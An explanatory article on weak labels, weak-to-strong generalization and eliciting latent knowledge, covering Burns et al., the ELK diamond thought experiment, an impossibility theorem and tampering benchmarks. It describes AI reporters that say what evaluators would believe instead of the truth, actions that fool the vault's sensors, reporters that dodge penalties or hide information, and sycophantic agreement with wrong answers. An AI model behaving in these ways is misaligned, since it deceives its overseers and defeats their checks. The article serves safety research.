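# Telling right from wrong generalisation when a model's training labels are unreliable

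## Why a score against the labels cannot settle the question

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from examples paired with answers, called labels. The labels come from crowd workers, specialists or, increasingly, other models, and all of these sources make mistakes. A label from a fallible source is called a weak label. The correct answer, which may differ from the label, is called the ground truth. A model trained on weak labels may learn the task its trainers intended, but it may also learn the labellers' habits, including their errors. Trainers usually check a model by setting aside some labelled examples and counting how often its answers match the labels. If some of the labels are wrong, that count measures agreement with the labellers rather than correctness.

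This problem affects most language models in use. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task. They commonly use fine-tuning to make a reward model, which learns from human raters' comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer the raters prefer. They then use its scores to train an assistant. When raters reliably prefer a wrong answer, a reward model that predicts their preferences accurately will score the wrong answer higher. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, expect the problem to grow as models take on work that people find harder to judge.

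### A thousand graded solutions

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct. It collects 500 correct and 500 wrong solutions and pays graders for each one they mark, so the graders rush. They label every solution accurately except the 200 wrong ones that are long and neatly laid out, which they mark as correct. As a result, 200 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

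A truthful model passes a solution exactly when the solution is correct. A model that copies the graders also passes incorrect solutions if they are long and neat. The truthful model matches 800 of the 1,000 labels and scores 80%, while the copying model matches them all. Against the ground truth, the truthful model scores 100% and the copying model scores 80%.

Fresh examples do not help if the same graders mark them. The graders will pass the neat wrong solutions again, so the copying model will get the better validation score even though it is the wrong one to select. A larger validation set only makes the company more confident in its mistake. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that accuracy on held-out noisy labels is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on the noisy distribution, and that a small set is enough for a tight estimate.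 The company can therefore estimate precisely how often each model will agree with its graders, but this does not show which model learned the right solution.

### When the errors are random

This example depends on the 200 errors having a pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the standard distinction between random and systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably from item to item, with no consistent direction, while systematic error departs from the intended meaning in a consistent and predictable way.

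So let the graders be careless differently. They judge every solution correctly, but one time in five, whatever the solution looks like, they tick the wrong box. A large model can still memorise the slips in its training set. On fresh solutions memory is useless, because nothing in the text of a solution indicates whether the grader's hand will slip. Let *r* be the share of fresh solutions that a model misjudges. Where the model is right it matches the label 80% of the time, and where it is wrong it matches 20% of the time, so its expected score is

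$$0.8(1-r) + 0.2r = 0.8 - 0.6r.$$

The score is highest when *r* is zero. The truthful model gets 80%, and no model can expect to do better.

| | Ground truth | Labels with the neatness error | Labels with random slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful model | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Copying model | 80% | 100% | 68% |

The truthful model gets 80% in both of the last two columns. A trainer who sees only that figure cannot tell whether a better model exists.

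Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove the general version. With *c* possible answers and a share η of labels flipped uniformly at random, a model whose true error rate is *R* has an error rate against the noisy labels of

$$R\left(1 - \frac{c\eta}{c-1}\right) + \eta.$$

With two answers and η = 0.2, this is 0.6*R* + 0.2, the same line as above. As long as the right answer remains the most likely label, the model that does best on the noisy labels also does best on the true labels. They also prove that no other kind of noise gives this guarantee for every set of candidate models and every distribution of data.

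Even without the guarantee, the truthful model sometimes scores higher. Suppose the graders pass only 80 of the 200 neat wrong solutions. The truthful model then scores 92%, and the model that passes all of them scores 88%. If the graders pass 120, the scores are reversed. The truthful model scores higher only when the graders pass fewer than half of these solutions. Toner and Storkey call noise class-preserving when the right label remains the most likely one for every input. Under such noise, no model can outscore a perfect one, but a perfect model usually isn't among the candidates. In one of their tests, on labels with 42% noise that swapped particular classes for each other, the decision tree with the best noisy score had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best tree available.

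Their experiments with neural networks went much better than this theory suggests. They used noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training, and in 93% of settings the resulting model was about as accurate as one chosen with clean labels, even for several kinds of non-uniform noise. This is evidence against the view that noisy validation is worthless. But they were choosing between successive snapshots of a single training run, and the noise was synthetic and class-preserving. Once they raised the noise past the class-preserving threshold, the noisy and clean choices diverged immediately. Graders who accept neat but wrong solutions more often than not are past that threshold from the start.

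Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran an experiment close to the thousand-solution example. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. One probe used only some of the activations and supplied the labels for a second probe, which used all of them and so could reproduce the first one's mistakes exactly. The second probe ended up barely more accurate than the first. When Burns and colleagues replaced the labels with equally inaccurate ones, made by flipping correct answers at random, the second probe became substantially more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

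### What real label errors look like

Real labellers resemble the first set of graders more than the second. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), people checked well-known datasets and found mainly systematic mislabelling. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling errors as a structured product of judgement and mental effort that varies with the item, the labeller and the circumstances.

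Models used as labellers pass on their own error patterns. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examines a model fine-tuned on a large language model's labels to find names in text. About 79% of the names the fine-tuned model missed, and 81% of those it marked only in part, were in places where the labelling model had also made an error. For names assigned to the wrong category, the share was 55%. Some of this overlap would occur anyway, since a difficult sentence can cause errors in any system, but the gap between error types suggests that certain mistakes are passed on much more readily than others.

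Such errors can change which model looks best. Word sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) re-scored fixed predictions from several systems as the labels were corrected. On the original labels, the specialised system SANDWiCH scored 86.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85.4%. On a manual revision from 2022, SANDWiCH scored 86.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 91.8%. After professional lexicographers corrected a further 211 labels, the scores were 85.2% and 95.6%. This last step may have favoured GPT-5.5, because the lexicographers reviewed only items on which a panel of GPT-5.5 variants disputed the existing label. But the 2022 revision did not select items this way, and it had already put GPT-5.5 ahead.

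SANDWiCH lost ground as the labels improved, as one would expect if it had learned some of the annotators' habits, but the re-scoring alone can't establish that cause. Philippov and colleagues have more direct evidence for other specialised systems. They relabelled the training corpus with frontier models and retrained three older systems without changing their design. The retrained systems scored several points higher on test sets that the relabelling had not changed.

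Correcting a small share of the labels can make a comparison between models more reliable. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compares two image classifiers on a validation set with 40% noisy labels and finds that their ranking depends strongly on how the errors arose. Relabelling a well-chosen 10% of the set reduced the bias in the choice between them, but this requires someone who can give the right answers for that 10%.

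### Wrong labels and missing labels

So far the model has worked on the same kind of input it learned from. Trainers often want a model to learn from cases people can grade and then handle cases they cannot. Inputs of a different kind from the training examples are called out of distribution (OOD). Handling them is a separate difficulty from unreliable labels, and it arises even when every training label is correct.

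Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles to test generalisation from easy to hard problems separately from label error. They fine-tuned models on easy puzzles, using the true best moves as labels, and tested them on puzzles with a difficulty rating above 2,000. The models did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The labels contained no errors for the models to copy, so they failed to improve because training on easy puzzles had not taught them what the hard ones required.

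The same gap can open between the two judges of mathematics. Suppose the graders now mark short school exercises with as much time as they like, so all 1,000 labels are right. One model judges whether a solution is correct, and the other predicts whether these graders would pass it. AI safety researchers study this pair as the truthful reporter and the model of its human judges. The two models agree on every training example and every held-out exercise, and both score 100%.

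Then the company uses both models to check 1,000 research-level proofs, 300 of which contain errors the graders would miss. The models give opposite verdicts on those 300. The earlier scores can't show which model is right, because the models agreed on every earlier example. If the company asks the graders to mark the new proofs, the first difficulty returns, and the second model scores 100% by their marks while the truthful one scores 70%. If it collects no labels, it has nothing to score the models against. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures in this situation can go unnoticed until they do serious damage.

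The distinction affects which remedies help. Better graders or a partly cleaned validation set can fix errors on familiar inputs, but they don't establish what a model does on inputs that no grader can assess. Harder training examples narrow that gap, but graders also tend to make more mistakes on them.

### What the trainers meant

Intended generalisation is behaviour on new inputs that follows the task the trainers meant, rather than the flaws in their labels. This definition has to refer to people's purposes. An examination board might buy the same 1,000 labels to forecast how its graders will mark next year's papers. For the board, the model that passes neat wrong solutions would be the good one, and the truthful model would be wrong 20% of the time. The solutions, labels and models are the same in both cases, so nothing in the data could determine which model generalises correctly.

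Other rules also fit the school exercises. If all the correct solutions end in a whole number and all the wrong ones in a fraction, a model that looks only at the last line also scores 100%, but it will reject correct solutions that end in a fraction. Any finite set of examples fits many such rules. Which one a model learns depends on what it learned before fine-tuning, which rules its training makes easy to find, and when the training stops. Burns and colleagues hope to rely on the first of these factors. A capable model may already have a good internal representation of the intended task, in which case the labels only need to indicate which task is meant. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

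Sometimes the trainers have not fully decided what they mean. Three professional lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hard items in the word-sense benchmark (a Fleiss kappa of 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and Philippov and colleagues removed 56 items for which the reviewers could not settle on an answer. Items like these have no single ground truth for a model to recover until somebody draws coarser distinctions.

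### Other measurements, and hidden answers

Changing the metric does not solve the problem. Many studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If a judge gives two correct solutions 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2, it scores the correct solution higher in three of the four possible correct-wrong pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC is convenient because it requires no cut-off between "correct" and "wrong", but somebody still has to specify which items are true. If the hurried graders do this, and the two models give only yes-or-no verdicts, with ties counting half, the truthful model gets 0.86 and the copying model gets 1.00.

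A trained model's fit to its labels is no more reliable as a guide. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on human labels, about 39% of which were wrong. After two passes through the data, its predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels, close to the true error rate. After forty passes, they disagreed with 0.6%. The classifier had fitted nearly all of the mistakes, so anyone judging the labels by its final predictions would have thought almost all of them were correct.

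Researchers therefore use testbeds, which are experiments where the correct answers exist but are used only for scoring. Burns and colleagues had a small model stand in for the fallible human labeller, trained a larger model on its labels, and scored the larger model against the correct answers. It is hard to keep perfectly to the rule of using those answers only for scoring, and they acknowledge that they checked their results against them many times while refining their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

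A testbed also needs a task that people can already grade, so it can't use the tasks of most concern, which nobody can grade. Its results carry over to those tasks only to the extent that the stand-in labeller makes the kinds of mistakes people would make on them. Burns and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their own design, noting that small models may make different mistakes from people and that future models may find human mistakes much easier to imitate.

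## A thought experiment: a truthful reporter and a model of its human judges

The two judges of mathematics, one truthful and one that predicts its graders, are a simple version of a thought experiment about a guarded diamond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety research group. They mostly set labelling errors aside and ask whether correct labels on easy cases are enough to teach a model to tell the truth about hard ones.

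### The diamond and the reporter

A company wants to protect a diamond in a vault whose sensors and actuators are too complicated for a person to operate. It trains a model, the predictor, to predict what the camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions, given the current footage. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure runs many action sequences through both models and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

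This procedure selects for videos in which the diamond looks safe. An action sequence that swaps the diamond for a glass copy, or puts a picture in front of the lens, can score as well as one that stops a thief. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat those too, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system.

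To predict the video correctly, though, the predictor has to account for the tampering. If it predicts a picture of a diamond because a screen will go up in front of the lens, then its internal state contains information about the screen. Information that a model uses but does not show in its output is called latent knowledge. To extract it, the company adds a reporter, a second output that can draw on everything the predictor has computed, and trains it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

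The company can only train the reporter on cases where people know the answer. It lets a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow every action and any tampering is obvious. It then uses people's answers as labels.

### Why both reporters fit the labels

Christiano and colleagues describe what the reporter might learn by supposing that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which and probabilities for inferring some variables from others. The two nets can have different variables. The predictor's net might have variables for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is.

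One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. It checks the points in the room for a diamond and answers accordingly. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from only the footage, the actions and the predicted video. Four cases show how their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" compare.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
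|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after taping a crooked photo over the lens | An obvious photo | No | No | No |
| The system swaps it for a perfect copy, using actions nobody can follow | Apparently the diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The first three cases can go into the training set because people label them correctly. On each one, a reporter that predicts the person's conclusion gives the same answer as a reporter that states the truth. Both match every label, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. More examples can't separate them, because the company includes only cases that people label correctly, and the two reporters agree on all of those.

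They give different answers in the fourth case, where the company has no correct label. If the company adds this case to the training data with the person's answer as the label, training penalises the direct translator for being right. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post that explains the report for general readers, argues that a single wrong label is enough to favour the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true". That claim is too strong if the wrong label is a random slip, because a model of the person's reasoning could not predict it either. The claim holds for the perfect copy, because the person's mistake follows from what the camera shows.

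### The counterexample method

Christiano and colleagues test possible remedies by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The builder can reply that the situation is inconsistent or that the method would work there. If neither reply succeeds, they reject the method, however unlikely the situation is.

The failure must be clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has information showing that the answer is wrong. The glass copy case meets these conditions because the predictor could not have forecast the video without representing the swap.

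This is a much stricter standard than engineers usually apply. Christiano and colleagues defend it by arguing that a method which works for human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. They can also examine many methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one. The drawback is that a counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it would.

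### Three remedies and their counterexamples

A trusted person could operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. She knows what she did, so her labels are correct even when the observers are wrong, and training on them penalises a reporter that simulates the observers.

The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates someone checking all hundred will match the operator's labels. It will still give the wrong answer when the security system uses a weakness that no person understands, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors. Better labels make the two reporters agree on more cases, but they can still disagree on the rest.

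Penalising complex reporters during training might favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator only has to encode how the predictor represents a few human concepts.

The translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on people. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, even finding the diamond may require a long set of rules. For a large enough predictor, the complexity penalty would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time, because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. They have a counterexample to that as well, but it only works if the training questions are fairly easy to answer by human reasoning, and they don't rule out a dataset that avoids it.

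**A penalty for working with many predictors.** The builder penalises a reporter according to the number of predictors with which it gives plausible answers. A translator depends on the details of one predictor and would produce nonsense if attached to a very different one, whereas a human simulator reads only the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. Astral Codex Ten compares this to playing a Japanese recording to someone who claims to translate Chinese. If they "translate" it fluently, they are making things up.

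A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to. If it finds the expected one, it simulates a person, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. It then works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score. It has to store a description of that predictor, but the description could be short even if the predictor is huge, just as the laws of physics are short even though they describe a vast number of atoms.

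The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge), which covers 197 proposals and awards totalling $274,000, describes two entrants' attempt to repair this remedy. Their repair also penalises any reporter that someone could easily convert into one that works with many predictors. The organisers replied that a human simulator could be scrambled so thoroughly that converting it would be as hard as building a new one. If simulating a person is much easier than translating, the scrambled simulator is still easier than translating.

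Some later counterexamples needed more pessimistic assumptions. One family of proposals rewards a reporter whose answers help another AI with a task. A bad reporter could hide useful information in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Simple consistency checks make this harder. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a reporter could defeat these checks only under a substantive further assumption about the world, and it gave the proposals prizes for that reason.

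### The 2026 impossibility result

These arguments are informal, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the central one into a theorem. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which show how the variables in an environment affect each other, what an agent observes before it decides, and what determines its score.

One of Friedl and colleagues' examples is a model that judges computer code. Let *Y* be whether the code is correct, *D* the model's answer and *E* the evaluator's verdict. The model scores 1 if *D* matches *E*, and 0 otherwise. An answer is truthful if it equals *Y*, and honest if it is the value of *Y* that the model considers most likely given what it observes. An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if it acts optimally under each of them. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that reports the evaluator's opinion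 an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human.

Their first theorem concerns an evaluator that makes learnable mistakes in training. If *x* is everything the model observes, a mistake is learnable when

$$\arg\max_y P(E=y\mid x) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid x).$$

The best guess about the judges' verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. An agent scores higher by matching the verdict, so every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator, meaning that it predicts the verdict and reports that.

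Toner and Storkey found the same boundary for class-preserving noise. The hurried mathematics graders' mistake becomes learnable once they mark more than half of the neat but wrong solutions as correct.

The second theorem covers the diamond case. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but makes mistakes under some other conditions. Suppose also that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, the method could produce any of them. Then the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

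The proof compares two goals, stating the truth and matching the evaluator:

1. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are optimal for both goals.
2. Consider an agent that pursues the second goal under all conditions. Its training behaviour is also optimal for the first goal, so the method may produce it.
3. Under some other conditions the evaluator is wrong. There the agent gives the evaluator's answer, while an honest agent would give the true one.

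The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows directly from the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so a method that produced an honest agent every time would still count as indifferent until the developers had grounds to believe it did. Their abstract states the conclusion for any method whose feedback depends only on behaviour, but that follows only if nothing else about the training gives developers a reason to expect one agent over the other. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is.

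Some of the other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The agent's model of the world has the same variables as the world itself, and every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. This removes the mismatch of concepts behind many of the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples, so the theorem shows that the ambiguity remains even when translation is trivial. The first theorem also needs technical conditions, including that the agent's answers don't change the parts of the world that determine its score.

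### Which assumption each way out would break

The first theorem no longer applies once learnable mistakes are removed from the training labels, but the second still does. A company that labels only the cases people can judge correctly may therefore still fail, though failure is no longer certain.

If evaluation were good enough, the assumption that the evaluator makes mistakes outside training would no longer hold. People might use AI assistants to understand plans they could not follow alone. But the evaluator would have to be right about every kind of case the model handles in use, and Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because training may pick up facts about the world with far less computation than assistants would need to explain them to people. The company could instead use the model only where its evaluators are reliable, but then it would have no help with the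 cases it wanted the model for.

A third approach uses information from inside the model to distinguish between agents that behave identically. The penalties on complexity and on working with many predictors attempt this. The theorem does not rule them out, although the earlier counterexamples still apply. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations represent. Researchers have begun to test whether probes can find that information in models trained to make errors on cue.

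Developers could also stop requiring the model to be robustly capable. A model too weak to predict its evaluator's mistakes may not copy them. Some optimists hope to rely on weaker systems whose work people can break into pieces they understand, and to use those systems to help find a better solution. This only postpones the problem, because the formal definition of a solution requires a capable agent.

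### What ordinary training produces

The remaining possibility is that ordinary training already favours the direct translator. If so, developers could learn this by experiment, and the method would no longer be indifferent in Friedl and colleagues' sense. Christiano and colleagues take this possibility seriously because the predictor has already inferred what happened, so putting that inference into words may be the most natural way to answer.

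Burns and colleagues hope that a capable model already represents the intended task. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add an argument from simplicity in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. Neural networks tend to fit simpler functions earlier in training, so a capable model may learn the task before it learns the labellers' quirks. Harris and colleagues also point out that some bad rules are simple, such as "agree with the user", which fits a great deal of human feedback.

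This reply is correct that a worst-case counterexample doesn't show what usually happens. But a claim about what usually happens also needs evidence, which has to come from cases where the two reporters disagree, like the fourth row of the table. Researchers need a testbed that includes such cases and whose labellers make the kinds of mistakes people would. They also need a sign that the model represents the relevant fact, since a model without that information could also answer wrongly. And they need enough runs, models and tasks to estimate a rate.

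In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a test of this kind from the diamond story. The vault is a list in a Python program, and snippets of code add, remove or disguise objects in it. One check tests for the diamond's shine, another for its hardness, and a third for its name in the printed contents. In one example, the code removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock and alters the other two checks, so all three wrongly indicate a diamond.

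The training set has 5,000 trusted snippets, on which the checks are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted snippets, all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues score a model by its AUROC at separating these from snippets where the checks pass and the diamond is present. A model that has only learned to predict the checks cannot tell the two groups apart and would score about 0.5. Training on the hidden correct answers showed that the task is easy for the model.

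Across four datasets, including this one, their techniques beat simple baselines in most cases but fell short of the maximum. The techniques could therefore partly recover the intended answer without correct labels for the untrusted cases, but plain fine-tuning was not enough. However, Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering code from templates, so the results may not carry over to tampering that a capable model discovers itself.

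The experiments by Harris and colleagues show why a single successful run would only weakly support the reply. They trained a model to check one-digit sums, but often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong ones. During training they told it how suggestible its evaluator was, and in testing they told it that the evaluator was not suggestible at all. The false-positive rate averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for training without the descriptions. But the nine runs, which differed only in their random seed, had different outcomes. In six the model learned to follow the description, and in three it went on agreeing with wrong sums.

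## Weak models teaching strong ones, scored against hidden answers

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the experiment that many later tests follow. They wanted to know what ordinary training produces when the labeller is less capable than the model being trained. They watched for the same failure as in the diamond story, the human simulator, which in this experiment is a model that answers as its labeller would.

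### The design

With a small model standing in for the human labeller, the procedure for each task has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the small model on half of a dataset, using the correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, and fine-tune a much larger model on those labels. This is the strong student. Its training never uses the correct answers.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers. This is the strong ceiling, and it stands for what the larger model can do when its labels are good.

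All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had been trained only to predict text. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family, not the original GPT-2.

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The first was 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. They turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to produce the best next move. The third was reward modelling, on the same human comparisons of replies that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

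In that third task, the "correct answers" are human preferences, so the experiment can show whether a student avoids a small model's mistakes about what people prefer, but not whether it avoids people's own mistakes.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarise each result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

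Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5.

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means it only matched its supervisor. If the student had scored 55%, below its supervisor, the PGR would be −0.25. With the hurried mathematics graders, whose labels were 80% accurate, the copying model would get 0 and the truthful model would get 1, assuming a ceiling of 100%. The ratio is unreliable when the ceiling is only slightly above the supervisor's score, because a tiny change in the student's score then changes the ratio a lot.

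Computing the PGR requires correct answers both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models, so a company can't compute it for proofs that nobody can check.

The PGR is also an average. A supervisor might review 100 programs and get 40 wrong, including 10 dangerous programs that it passes as safe. If a student corrects 10 of the other 30 mistakes and copies everything else, its accuracy is 70%. With a ceiling of 80%, its PGR is 0.5, but it still passes those 10 dangerous programs as safe.

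### What the students recovered

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, even with plain fine-tuning on the weak labels. The share of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the student gets larger | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | A loss that rewards confidence |
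| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays poor | First training on the text of the replies |

In their introduction, Burns and colleagues give their headline result for the language tasks, which is that GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. Their detailed results give a median of only about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The two figures seem to describe the same models, because in both places they report that the confidence loss raised recovery to nearly 80%. They don't explain the difference. The lower figure is the safer baseline.

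The chess results show another weakness in PGR. Some students with very weak supervisors beat those supervisors but did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. PGR compares a student with its supervisor, not with the model before fine-tuning, so it can be positive even when fine-tuning made the model worse. Burns and colleagues got better chess results by having the smallest model train a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next size up. This method, called bootstrapping, helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

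The poor result on reward modelling matters most in practice, because developers use reward models to train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual method of training on human ratings would probably work badly for models much more capable than the raters. They found a partial remedy, which was to train the student to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad, before using the weak labels. This extra training included no information about which replies people preferred, but it raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Their explanation is that it may make the difference between good and bad replies more salient, meaning that the model's internal representations separate the two more readily.

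### Detecting copied errors

The PGR reflects how many errors a student makes but not where they come from, so Burns and colleagues also measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. If the student and supervisor agreed on every question, the PGR would be 0.

If the supervisor with 60% accuracy and the student with 70% agree on 50 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, the student has repeated 10 of the supervisor's 40 errors. If they agree on 80, it has repeated 25 of them. The PGR is 0.5 in both cases, even though the student repeats more than twice as many of the supervisor's errors in the second.

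A perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. Students trained with plain fine-tuning often agreed noticeably more than that on all three kinds of task, so they were repeating some of the supervisor's errors. Trainers can measure agreement without an answer key, but they need to know the supervisor's accuracy to interpret it. A student can also make the same error as its supervisor without copying it, because some questions are hard for any model, and two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer.

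The change in the student's accuracy during training is stronger evidence of copying. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. It could not have memorised labels it had not yet seen, so it must have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors.

This made it important to stop training at the right moment. On the language tasks, choosing the stopping point by the correct answers gave a PGR about 10 points higher than choosing it by the weak labels. Toner and Storkey found that a good stopping point can usually be chosen using noisy labels, but their noise was synthetic, whereas these errors came from a model. Burns and colleagues say that stopping by the correct answers is cheating, and they used it only to estimate how much the copying lowered performance.

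Unexpectedly, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the mistakes of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data.

They also found that a student's internal activations could improve more than its answers. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained with correct answers reached 72% accuracy on the original model. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, a new probe trained the same way reached 78%. Full fine-tuning on correct answers reached 82%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations, although training the probe still required correct answers.

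### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning penalises a student for every departure from its supervisor, including the justified ones. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability the student gives to "yes", and *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*) is the supervisor's. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is *f*(*x*) rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold *t*, and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from its target. The weight α sets how much the student's rounded answer counts.

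The formula trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's answer and its own. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Under plain fine-tuning the target is 0.3, so training lowers the student's probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's 0.8 is rounded up to 1, and with α at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's probability slightly. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student can first learn from the labels what the task is.

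For the largest gap between the models, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student almost matched the ceiling. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few settings the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it was trained on. Smaller students did slightly worse with the extra term than without it.

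The method implicitly relies on knowing what proportion of answers should be "yes". It adjusts the threshold so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes", which suits these datasets because Burns and colleagues had balanced them. On other datasets, trainers would have to estimate the proportion from the supervisor's labels, which may be wrong. Related confidence losses did badly on very unbalanced data.

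More fundamentally, the term strengthens whatever the student already tends to predict, which helps if those predictions are better than the supervisor's labels. If the student is confidently following a wrong rule, the term will reinforce that rule, and the student's lower agreement with the supervisor will look like progress.

### The replication on open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the language experiments in 2024. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 8B, with eight billion. EleutherAI measured performance by AUROC instead of accuracy. All the models scored nearly perfectly on four of the 25 datasets, which left no gap between supervisor and student to recover. The student beat its supervisor on each of the other 21.

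The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models. The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but by varying amounts, and two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. EleutherAI calls this weak evidence. It also points out that Burns and colleagues had seen little benefit between models of about these sizes, so the result doesn't contradict their gains with GPT-4.

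None of the other changes helped consistently:

- The group had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, twice over.
- It replaced the rounded answer in the confidence loss with the student's unrounded probability.
- It trained only on examples where the student was unsure.
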